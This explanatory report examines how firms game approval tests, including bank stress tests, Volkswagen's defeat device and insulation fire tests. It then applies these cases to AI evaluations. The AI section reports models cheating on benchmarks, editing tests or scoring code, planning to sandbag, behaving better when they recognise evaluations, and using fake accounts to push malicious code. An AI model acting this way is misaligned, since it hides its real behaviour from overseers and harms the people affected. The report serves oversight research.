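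Even a real rise in a bank's capital ratio can weaken the bank in other ways. According to Cuzzola and colleagues, the tested banks' liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money it could lose in a 30-day crisis, fell by about 30% before the 2021 and 2023 tests. Their average was above 200%, so a fall of 30% would still leave a typical bank well over the required 100%. But the stress test concentrates on capital and largely ignores liquidity, and the banks seem to have used up some of their safety margin in liquidity to look better on capital.

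Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed the European stress test in July 2011 with a core capital ratio of 10.4% after the hypothetical recession, more than twice the 5% pass mark. In October the Belgian and French governments had to rescue it and break it up. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders withdrew their funding. It could have reported every figure honestly and still passed, because the test measured capital and Dexia's immediate problem was a shortage of cash. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that it had dressed up its balance sheet or adjusted its models.

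## When gaming a test pays

Window dressing is easy to explain as a matter of profit, since it costs a bank little and carries almost no risk of punishment. It is harder to explain Volkswagen's defeat device this way, because it cost the company more than €32 billion.

### The basic comparison

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed law enforcement in terms of the probability of catching an offender and the size of the punishment. Applied to an approval test, his approach implies that gaming is cheaper than complying when

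G + p × F < C

G is the cost of gaming, p the probability of detection, C the cost of real compliance, and F the penalty, which includes recalls, compensation and lost sales as well as fines.

Suppose compliance costs a manufacturer €300 million, gaming costs €10 million and the penalty for being caught is €2 billion. Gaming saves €290 million, so it pays if the probability of detection is below 14.5% (290 ÷ 2,000). If the penalty is €30 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%. If it is only €100 million, gaming pays even when detection is certain, because the total cost of €110 million is less than the cost of compliance.

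Raising penalties is often cheaper for governments than hiring inspectors, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. Very large penalties also make a firm's decision about whether to game a test depend on whether it estimates the chance of detection at 0.5% or 2%, and hardly anyone has enough experience to tell these apart.

The best general estimate of detection, from *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), is that about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light in normal times. At that rate, a penalty of €870 million would be enough to deter the invented manufacturer. Detection rates for product tests may be quite different, but a firm facing a penalty in the billions would need to be very confident of escaping detection for cheating to look worthwhile.

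### Why firms risk such large losses

Volkswagen seems to have badly underestimated the penalty. In its defence against a shareholder lawsuit (reprinted in Automotive World's *Volkswagen considers shareholder lawsuit to be without merit*), the company said that until September 2015 it had expected the matter to involve about 500,000 cars and fines in the tens or low hundreds of millions. The highest American fine in comparable cases had been $100 million for 1.1 million vehicles, or about $91 each. Volkswagen's plea deal and civil settlement with the American government came to about $7,300 a car, 80 times as much.

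Volkswagen had a reason to say this, since it was arguing that it had nothing important to disclose to investors. The statement also describes what managers expected in 2015, not what engineers expected when they designed the software nearly a decade earlier. But the precedents available to those engineers were no more frightening. A manufacturer making the same decision today would have to consider Cummins, whose 2023 penalty was about $1,700 per engine involved.

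People who decide to game a test may also bear little of the loss. Suppose a manager owns 0.1% of the invented company and will get a €2 million bonus if the product launches on time. If gaming saves the company €290 million but carries a 5% chance of a €30 billion penalty, the company loses about €1.2 billion on average. The manager's share of that loss is about €1.2 million, which is less than the bonus.

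Volkswagen's former executives were to pay little compared with the damage. In July 2021, shareholders approved a €288 million settlement of claims against four of them, which is less than 1% of what the scandal had cost (Insurance Journal, 2021). Insurers were to provide €270 million, Martin Winterkorn, the former chief executive, €11.2 million, and Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, €4.1 million. Germany's highest civil court later struck down the shareholders' approval of the insurance part (Insurance Journal, 2025). In October 2026, a court in Celle also ruled against the approval of Stadler's settlement (ntv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026). Stadler may yet have to pay more, since Autohaus' *Dieselskandal* puts the damage attributed to him at about €300 million.

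Prison is different because nobody can insure against it. The German broadcaster DW reported sentences of four and a half years for a former head of diesel engine development and two years and seven months for a former head of drive electronics. If the two had thought such sentences likely, saving the company money would hardly have been worth it to them.

Gaming a test can also be easier to arrange inside a company than complying with it. Volkswagen says that a group below board level changed a small number of the engine software's roughly 15,000 algorithms, within the existing budget and without needing to involve their superiors. Complying would probably have required them to ask for more time or money. However, American prosecutors accused supervisors of taking part in the cover-up.

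Firms can also get into serious trouble gradually. Volkswagen and Kingspan both gamed their tests more elaborately over the years. After a firm has gamed a test, it may find staying silent cheaper than confessing. If the invented manufacturer put the chance of detection at 20%, it would comply from the outset, because complying costs €300 million and gaming would cost €410 million on average. Once it has gamed the test, though, staying silent has an expected cost of €400 million, while confessing costs €300 million for real compliance plus a penalty. The regulator would have to cut the penalty for a confession from €2,000 million to less than €100 million to make confessing cheaper.

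Finally, a firm may believe its competitors are cheating, as Celotex believed Kingspan was. Cheating by rivals makes compliance more expensive, because an honest firm loses sales as well as paying for better engineering. It also makes bad results look normal. Volkswagen said in its statement that differences between laboratory and road emissions "exist at all automobile manufacturers". That was true, and it may help to explain why a November 2014 memo to Winterkorn mentioned a cost of only about €20 million for the American diesel problem. But Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that gaming can be profitable even when every rival is honest, so suspicion of competitors can add to a firm's motive but isn't necessary for it.

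### Effort moves to what the test measures

The comparison so far assumes a firm either pays for compliance or doesn't. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a more common situation, in which an employee divides effort between several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

In the simplest version, there is one measured task and one unmeasured task. The worker does some of both without being pushed, because people don't dislike all work. The employer pays a reward, α, for each unit of the measured task. If the measurement is exact, the best reward is

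α = B₁ − B₂ × k

B₁ is the employer's gain from another unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the gain from another unit on the unmeasured task. The last term, k, is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Suppose an extra hour teaching the basic skills in the test is worth 10, and an hour teaching reasoning and writing is worth 16. If each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from reasoning and writing, the best reward is 10 − 16 × 0.5 = 2. If it takes a full hour, the same calculation gives −6, so any bonus for test scores does harm and the school should pay a fixed salary. Even a perfectly accurate test of basic skills would not change this, because it would still leave out reasoning and writing.

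Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Homeowners can measure lateness more easily than careful work, which a builder in a hurry would neglect. Commercial construction contracts often do reward finishing on time, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Other explanations are possible, such as homeowners changing their minds about the design.

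The bank evidence fits the model well. Before the European stress tests, which focus on capital, tested banks' capital ratios rose and their liquidity ratios fell. The obvious remedy is to attach a smaller reward to the test, but a regulator that decides whether a product may be sold at all can do little to reduce the reward. The model doesn't require dishonesty, since a teacher who concentrates on basic skills is still teaching them, so a different model is needed to explain faked results.

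### Tests that the tested firm can falsify

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) examines which test a regulator should choose when it knows that firms can secretly alter the test's inputs. Its examples include defeat devices and banks that misreport their holdings. In the model, every firm wants approval, and bigger lies have worse consequences for the firm, including higher expected fines and more damage to its reputation.

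Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 80 mg/km, approval is worth €200 million to a carmaker, and disguising each mg/km of emissions costs €10 million. If the pass mark is also 80, the maker of a car that emits 90 can fake a pass for €100 million, which is less than approval is worth. The regulator can prevent this by lowering the pass mark to 60, because faking a pass for a car that emits even 81 would then cost €210 million. But a car that emits 75, which is legal, would now fail without faking, so its maker would spend €150 million to disguise 15 mg/km and get approval.

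The regulator therefore approves all the legal cars and none of the illegal ones, even though some of the results are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best possible test has to induce it.

The outcome is worse when faking is cheap. If it costs €1 million per milligram, even a pass mark of zero would not deter the maker of a car just over the limit. The maker could fake a perfect result for €80 million and still come out €120 million ahead. To remove the temptation while still approving every legal car, the regulator would have to give that car a 60% chance of approval without faking, which is also worth €120 million. If faking costs even less, the regulator must also reject some legal cars. If faking is free, the test provides no information.

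The main result is that the regulator should make the pass mark stricter than the real standard and, if faking is cheap, sometimes approve products that fall short so that their makers don't bother to fake. Either policy would be hard to defend in public. An honest carmaker whose car was legal but missed the pass mark by 15 mg would lose its approval. The regulator would also need to know roughly how much faking costs, and that cost has to rise with the size of the lie. For software it may barely rise, because changing a few algorithms can hide large excess emissions almost as easily as small ones. A stricter pass mark would then mostly hurt honest manufacturers, unless the expected fine grew with the excess.

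In the model, a regulator that can see whether and how far a firm has falsified its result can discount the result accordingly, and the threat of this discount makes faking less attractive. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking is cheap, and that the regulator can learn nothing without detection when faking is free.

Cetemen and Dilmé (2026), in *Dynamic Test Design*, studied a decision-maker who can keep testing someone on probation before hiring or firing them, but cannot commit to future decisions. They found that the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively the decision-maker can test. The decision-maker ends up either deciding correctly but late, or deciding at once and risking a mistake. A regulator under pressure to approve products quickly faces a similar choice.

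### Conditions that favour gaming

Based on the models and the cases, six conditions seem to make gaming more attractive. Most of them apply to most of the cases, but the exceptions are more informative.

| Condition | Cars | Insulation | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing threshold | Yes for nitrogen oxides and crash tests, no for CO2 | Yes | No pass mark in recent European tests |
| Known procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the scenario before the balance-sheet date |
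| Firm controls the tested item | Yes, except the charging assumption for plug-in hybrids | Yes, including the rest of the wall | Yes |
| Result cheaper to move than reality | Yes | Yes | Yes for securities, much less so for loans |
| Slow discovery | Yes | Yes | No, supervisors see later figures |
| Harm falls on others | Yes for pollution, less so for fuel use and crashes | Yes | Partly |

An all-or-nothing threshold makes a small change in the result very valuable to a firm that would otherwise narrowly fail the test. But firms also game tests without such a threshold, as carmakers did with the CO2 test, where the fine for missing the target rises with every gram. A threshold probably concentrates gaming among firms close to it, while a sliding scale gives all firms some reason to game the test.

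All the tests in these cases had a known procedure, so the cases can't show how much an unknown procedure would reduce gaming. European banks did not know the scenario when they prepared their balance sheets, but the weakest raised their starting ratios anyway.

Firms usually have a lot of control over the item being tested. According to a US Environmental Protection Agency passage that Perez-Richet and Skreta quote, manufacturers do most emissions testing at their own facilities, and the agency audits the data and repeats some of the tests. A firm can also benefit from a flawed test formula without altering the item, as with plug-in hybrids.

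Whether firms game a test seems to depend most on how much easier it is to change the result than to change what the test is meant to measure. The best evidence comes from the German banks that, after a review, reversed their securities sales but not their cuts in risky lending, although the date and supervisor were the same for both. García's finding that banks did not shrink to avoid being tested also supports this.

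Slow discovery protected Volkswagen for years and Kingspan for more than a decade. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators were important in detecting fraud, and that detection did not rely on obvious watchdogs such as auditors and the securities regulator. People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could expect a financial reward. Daihatsu's whistleblower fits this pattern. But quick discovery doesn't deter firms if no penalty follows. Banks window-dress even though supervisors can see the reversal within months.

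The last condition is also weaker than it looks. Drivers pay for the extra fuel their cars use and can notice it at the pump, but the fuel gap still grew for years. Reynaert and Sallee's explanation is that buyers also gained from lower prices. Someone who buys a car with a falsified crash test bears the risk personally but can't discover the problem by driving.

These conditions come partly from the cases in the table, so a good fit with those cases is not independent confirmation. A proper check would need tests that meet most of the conditions but that firms have not gamed.

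### How common gaming is

Even a long list of published scandals can't show what share of firms game their tests, because it leaves out both the firms that comply and the firms that cheat without getting caught. Scandals may also give a misleading idea of the penalty, since the most expensive cases get the most attention.

Dyck and colleagues found a way to estimate how much accounting and securities fraud goes undetected. The audit firm Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron in 2001. New auditors, journalists and investors then examined its former clients much more closely. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the collapse, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them. If, for example, 3% of Andersen's former clients were found to have cheated, compared with 1% of other companies,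 normal scrutiny would be finding about a third of the frauds.

The actual estimate is 33%, with a range of 24% to 45%. It assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports. It is more likely too high than too low, because even intense scrutiny misses some frauds. On this basis, about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

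Most large companies do not commit securities fraud in a given year, even though two-thirds of those that do may not be caught. The share that commit fraud is 10%, but it rises to 41% if fraud includes any misstatement in the accounts beyond a clerical error. The rate of test gaming also depends on the definition, since illegal defeat devices are presumably much rarer than legal tuning to a published test cycle.

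The English diesel litigation shows how far accusations can exceed proven violations, although the outcome there depended largely on a narrow legal definition.

Flawed tests can also do some good. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, an employer should reward a measured task more than it is worth by itself when effort on it makes the unmeasured task easier. A better catalyst has this kind of effect, because it lowers emissions on the road as well as in the test. Real CO2 emissions from new European cars fell under the old test despite the gaming, although part of that fall would probably have happened without a standard.

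Industry-wide studies are a better guide than scandals to how common gaming is. They found window dressing mainly among the weakest European banks, but a growing gap between tested and real-world CO2 emissions at every carmaker. A minority of firms may game one test while almost all game another, depending on how much gaming costs and whether it is legal. There is no comparable survey of insulation makers. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry examined Kingspan and Celotex because of a fire, so their conduct is weak evidence of how many other manufacturers did the same.

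## AI developers and the tests they face now

Most tests of AI models are not approval tests. A car that fails type approval stays off the European market, while a developer whose chatbot does badly in a public ranking can usually release it anyway. Four kinds of test matter most to the leading developers in late 2026:

| Test | Who runs it | What depends on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks and leaderboards | Developers, researchers and ranking websites | Publicity and customers |
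| Safety frameworks | The developer | Whether the developer's own rules require more safeguards or a delay |
| Government testing | Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Mainly what the developer fixes |
| Outside audits | Auditors that the developer hires | Not yet clear |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether an AI agent can fix bugs in real software. Developers quote benchmark scores when they launch a model.

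A safety framework is a document in which a developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and promises safeguards if a model crosses them. The major American developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to keep to such frameworks, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to these policies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish a framework and follow it. These frameworks are the nearest thing AI has to an approval test, but the developer writes the conditions, runs the tests and judges the results.

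The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this testing as a collaboration whose findings help developers strengthen their safeguards, not as a licence to release the models.

Outside audits are the newest of these tests. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment implements an accord signed with President Trump in September, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes as voluntary.

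### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Gallagher lists several disputes over safety frameworks, including one about xAI. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. A firm that stopped improving its model once it met the limit would get a result like that, but a single score could also be a coincidence.

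In February 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's own framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. European carmakers have also argued over the wording of the defeat device rules, but they did not write those rules, and a court could settle the argument.

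Google's case resembles Kingspan's use of an old fire test for a new foam. Google had promised to run new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. That February it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model. This is plausible, but Google has not confirmed it.

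The most direct evidence about incentives comes from Anthropic. Its original framework committed it to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, a commitment it dropped in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the framework, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Gallagher treats the change as proof that companies abandon voluntary commitments when they become burdensome. Dropping a threshold also gives a developer less reason to skew its test results, but the public loses whatever protection the threshold gave.

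The legal penalties are small compared with the stakes. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day. If following a framework would delay an important model by even a day, the fine alone could not deter a developer from breaking it, even if the developer was certain to be caught, though damage to its reputation might.

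### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduced on his blog, described Llama 4 Maverick as the best model in its class and mentioned "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess, on which the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model is

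share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is its lead in points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed this was the model Meta had released. When they tried the released model, they noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard.

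LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer answers in them, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement that Willison also quotes, LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena changed its rules and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking. According to the news site AINews, that version ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

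Meta said that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was optimised for chat. It had put "experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But heise points out that readers of the ranking were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

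Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account as he left the company. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on poor terms and said he had had almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may have heard this second-hand. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

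The version of Maverick on the leaderboard was a special specimen, like Kingspan's trial foam. The main difference is that outsiders noticed the deception, if it was one, within days instead of years. Anyone could download Maverick and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard, whereas Kingspan's customers could not burn down a nine-metre wall to check its claims. The leaderboard result won Meta attention but not permission to sell anything, so it is weak evidence of what a developer would do in a test with legal consequences. Both the rewards and the penalties would be larger in such a test.

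A developer can also raise its leaderboard ranking by entering many variants of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and that a few favoured developers could test in private and withdraw scores they did not like. LMArena disputed the paper's conclusions.

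Some of the benefit of picking the highest-rated variant is real, since that variant may be better than the others, but the rest is luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Rating the chosen variant again with only new votes would remove this upward bias, but not the advantage of having tuned the model to the voters' taste.

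### Contaminated benchmarks

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. If a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to 20 of the 100 questions in a test, its expected score is 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. That is 8 points higher than its expected score on new problems of the same kind.

Contamination can be accidental. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. A developer might filter this material out carefully, carelessly or not at all, and an outsider who sees only the score can't tell which. A developer that neglects to check its training data can get much the same result as Campbell's contractors in Texarkana, who deliberately taught the answers.

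Models can also find the answers during the test. NIST, the American standards institute, collected several examples in late 2025. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that some looked up benchmark answers on the web. When it blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. On SWE-bench Verified, users found that agents had looked in the code's stored history, which contained information about later versions. METR, a research organisation, saw models modify the tests or the scoring code.

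Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. A benchmark with loopholes may therefore become less reliable as models improve, even if developers don't change their behavior.

NIST considers whether the model did something other than what the evaluator meant to test, regardless of whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This is sensible for judging a score, but judging a developer also depends on whether the developer knew about the problem and published the score anyway.

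### When the model recognises the test

Someone at Volkswagen had to decide to install its test-recognising software. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, distinguish test failures that people caused from those that nobody planned. Some smartphone manufacturers, for instance, install software that boosts a phone's performance during common benchmarks. But in an experiment with self-copying computer programs, researchers tried to breed out fast replication by checking the programs' speed in particular test episodes, and the programs evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast everywhere else. The selection process had favoured programs that happened to behave differently when checked, although nobody had written a test detector.

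Training an AI model is also a selection process, and large models are trained on a lot of text about how people test AI. Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers.

This ability, called evaluation awareness, can make even a large number of clean results uninformative. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a developer that thinks there is a 50% chance its model is misaligned and runs 1,000 tests. If a misaligned model would misbehave 1% of the time whether or not it was being tested, it would almost certainly misbehave in at least one test (the chance of a clean record is 0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). A clean record would therefore reduce the probability of misalignment to less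 than 1 in 20,000. If a misaligned model would recognise every test and behave well in all of them, a clean record is certain whether or not the model is misaligned, so the probability stays at 50%. By the same arithmetic, if it would recognise 90% of the tests, only the other 100 are informative, and a clean record reduces the probability to about 27%.

Recent measurements suggest that models often notice tests, although the figures measure different things:

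- AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The think tank IAPS reports these results in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.
- Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, according to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.
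- Anthropic found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, recounts.

A model that flagged every conversation as a test would catch 100% of tests without being able to tell them from ordinary use. To measure how well a model distinguishes the two, an evaluator also has to count how often it flags conversations with real users.

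### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the test only if the model acts on it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The size and even the direction of the effect are harder to establish. According to cheema, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of either.

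In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) measured how often Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated at a task designed to tempt it. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence explaining that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same addition, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison used a single task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that wasn't designed as a trap, so its good behaviour in obvious tests may not extend much beyond them.

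Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The difference was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was about. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

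The sentence that peralice added may explain why the two findings differ. It told the model both that it was being tested and that the test measured behaviour, which is close to giving it the objective. If so, a model may look worse than it is when it guesses wrongly what a test measures, and better when it guesses correctly. More capable models will presumably guess correctly more often, so it would be unwise to assume that the reassuring direction of OpenAI's finding will last.

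In nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. A regulator could not tell which explanation was right from the test results alone.

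A test may also mislead for reasons other than evaluation awareness. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, gives two: test suites leave out many situations, and those they include may not be typical of real use.

### Ferrara's definition of an AI defeat device

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the language of emissions law to all of these problems. In Ferrara's definition, a model contains a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

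1. **A signal.** Some measurable property of the input distinguishes the test from ordinary use.
2. **A concealed change.** The model behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the model nor the people who operate it have declared this.
3. **A favourable gap.** The model does better on the test's stated criterion than it does in ordinary use:

   average result in the test − average result in use ≥ Δ, where Δ is greater than zero.

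Ferrara's definition of a defeat device does not require intent. He calls a device "engineered" if somebody built it in and "emergent" if it arose in training. A model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a safety test has no defeat device, since the change in behaviour is not concealed. A model that does worse on unfamiliar questions doesn't have one either, since no signal triggers the change.

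Ferrara's definition differs from the American legal one in how it treats disclosure. A carmaker that discloses a device can still be breaking American law, because the legal test is the device's effect on emissions. Under Ferrara's definition, disclosure exempts a model. This makes sense for an open refusal but would be a strange rule for a regulator, since a developer could escape it by announcing that its model behaves better in tests.

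Ferrara counts Llama 4 Maverick as an engineered device. The signal was where the question came from, since people on LMArena got the experimental variant and people who downloaded Maverick got another model. The two rankings show the favourable gap. But no single model changed its behaviour, so the definition fits only if "the model" means everything that Meta called Llama 4 Maverick. The concealment was also partial, since Meta called the variant experimental but did not explain how it differed from the public release. "Special specimen" describes the case better and suggests a simpler remedy, which is to test the public release.

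Evaluation awareness counts as gaming more clearly in some models than in others. Ferrara cites research showing that models can pick up the signal, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished tests from real use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 also changed its behaviour in a favourable direction, but the signal was a sentence peralice had added, not something the model had spotted itself. The tests in OpenAI's study misrepresented its six models, but the models were hardly gaming them, because they did worse in the tests and so failed the last condition, that the change be favourable.

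Whether a developer conceals a change in its model's behavior during a test depends on what it publishes. Anthropic reported that awareness of a test shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of transcripts, which could count as declaring the change. But it did not report how the choices changed, so readers still couldn't correct the results for the effect.

Ferrara also counts contamination as a defeat device, because a model does better on questions it has memorised. That stretches the term a long way, since few people would say a pupil who happened to have seen an exam question was using a defeat device.

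Of the 30 cases that Ferrara collected, 19 were emergent and 11 engineered. Ferrara chose cases that already met the definition, so these numbers do not measure how common either kind is. But the emergent cases show that a rule against building defeat devices would not be enough for AI, because a developer could follow it and still release a model that behaves better in tests. The developer would then be responsible for looking for the problem, reporting it and no longer relying on the affected results.

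### How far to trust developers' own results

Developers do publish findings that make their models look bad. Hsu and Arnesen's study is on OpenAI's website. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates the runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes the shortcomings of each of its methods. This is a real difference from Volkswagen, which denied its defeat device for months after regulators had the measurements.

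Anthropic's assessment does not prove that the company was completely candid. AISI had published its report on the Mythos 5 incident in August, more than two months earlier, so the main facts were already public. Outsiders also cannot count the findings that a company decided not to publish. And a company risks less by being candid while no regulator can refuse a release because of what it discloses.

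Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that developers are structurally incapable of ensuring safety by evaluating themselves. They give three reasons. Companies want to launch, so they design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready. Their testers are mostly adult technical professionals, who may not foresee how a child or a confused elderly person will use the model. And testing happens before release, while many harms build up over months of use. The first reason, about incentives, matches Karnofsky's account. The other two would apply equally to an outside tester with a similar staff and schedule, so independence alone would not solve these problems.

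*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for outside checks. Several contributors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from more auditing, but the case for it does not depend on their motives. According to the paper, most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals exact test conditions or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". When developers allow closer access, they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

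Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor hired by the end of 2026 could therefore catch mistakes and some misleading claims, but could not promise to detect a determined attempt to mislead.

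Monitoring a model in use could provide some of the missing evidence, as road measurements did for diesel cars, but monitoring is getting harder too. Many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

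An auditor can also become too close to its client, as the fire-testing company BRE did with the insulation makers. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial relationships, use standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to audits paid for by the company being audited.

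Gallagher also points out that an honest auditor can only check a company against some standard. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework that was much thinner than its voluntary one and, according to Gallagher, attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because it requires so little. Defenders of SB 53, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, reply that the technology is changing too fast for legislators to write better technical standards. Under the White House timetable that Reuters reported, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Until then, auditors will mostly be checking companies against the companies' own rules.

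## Easing AI restrictions when a readiness measure is met

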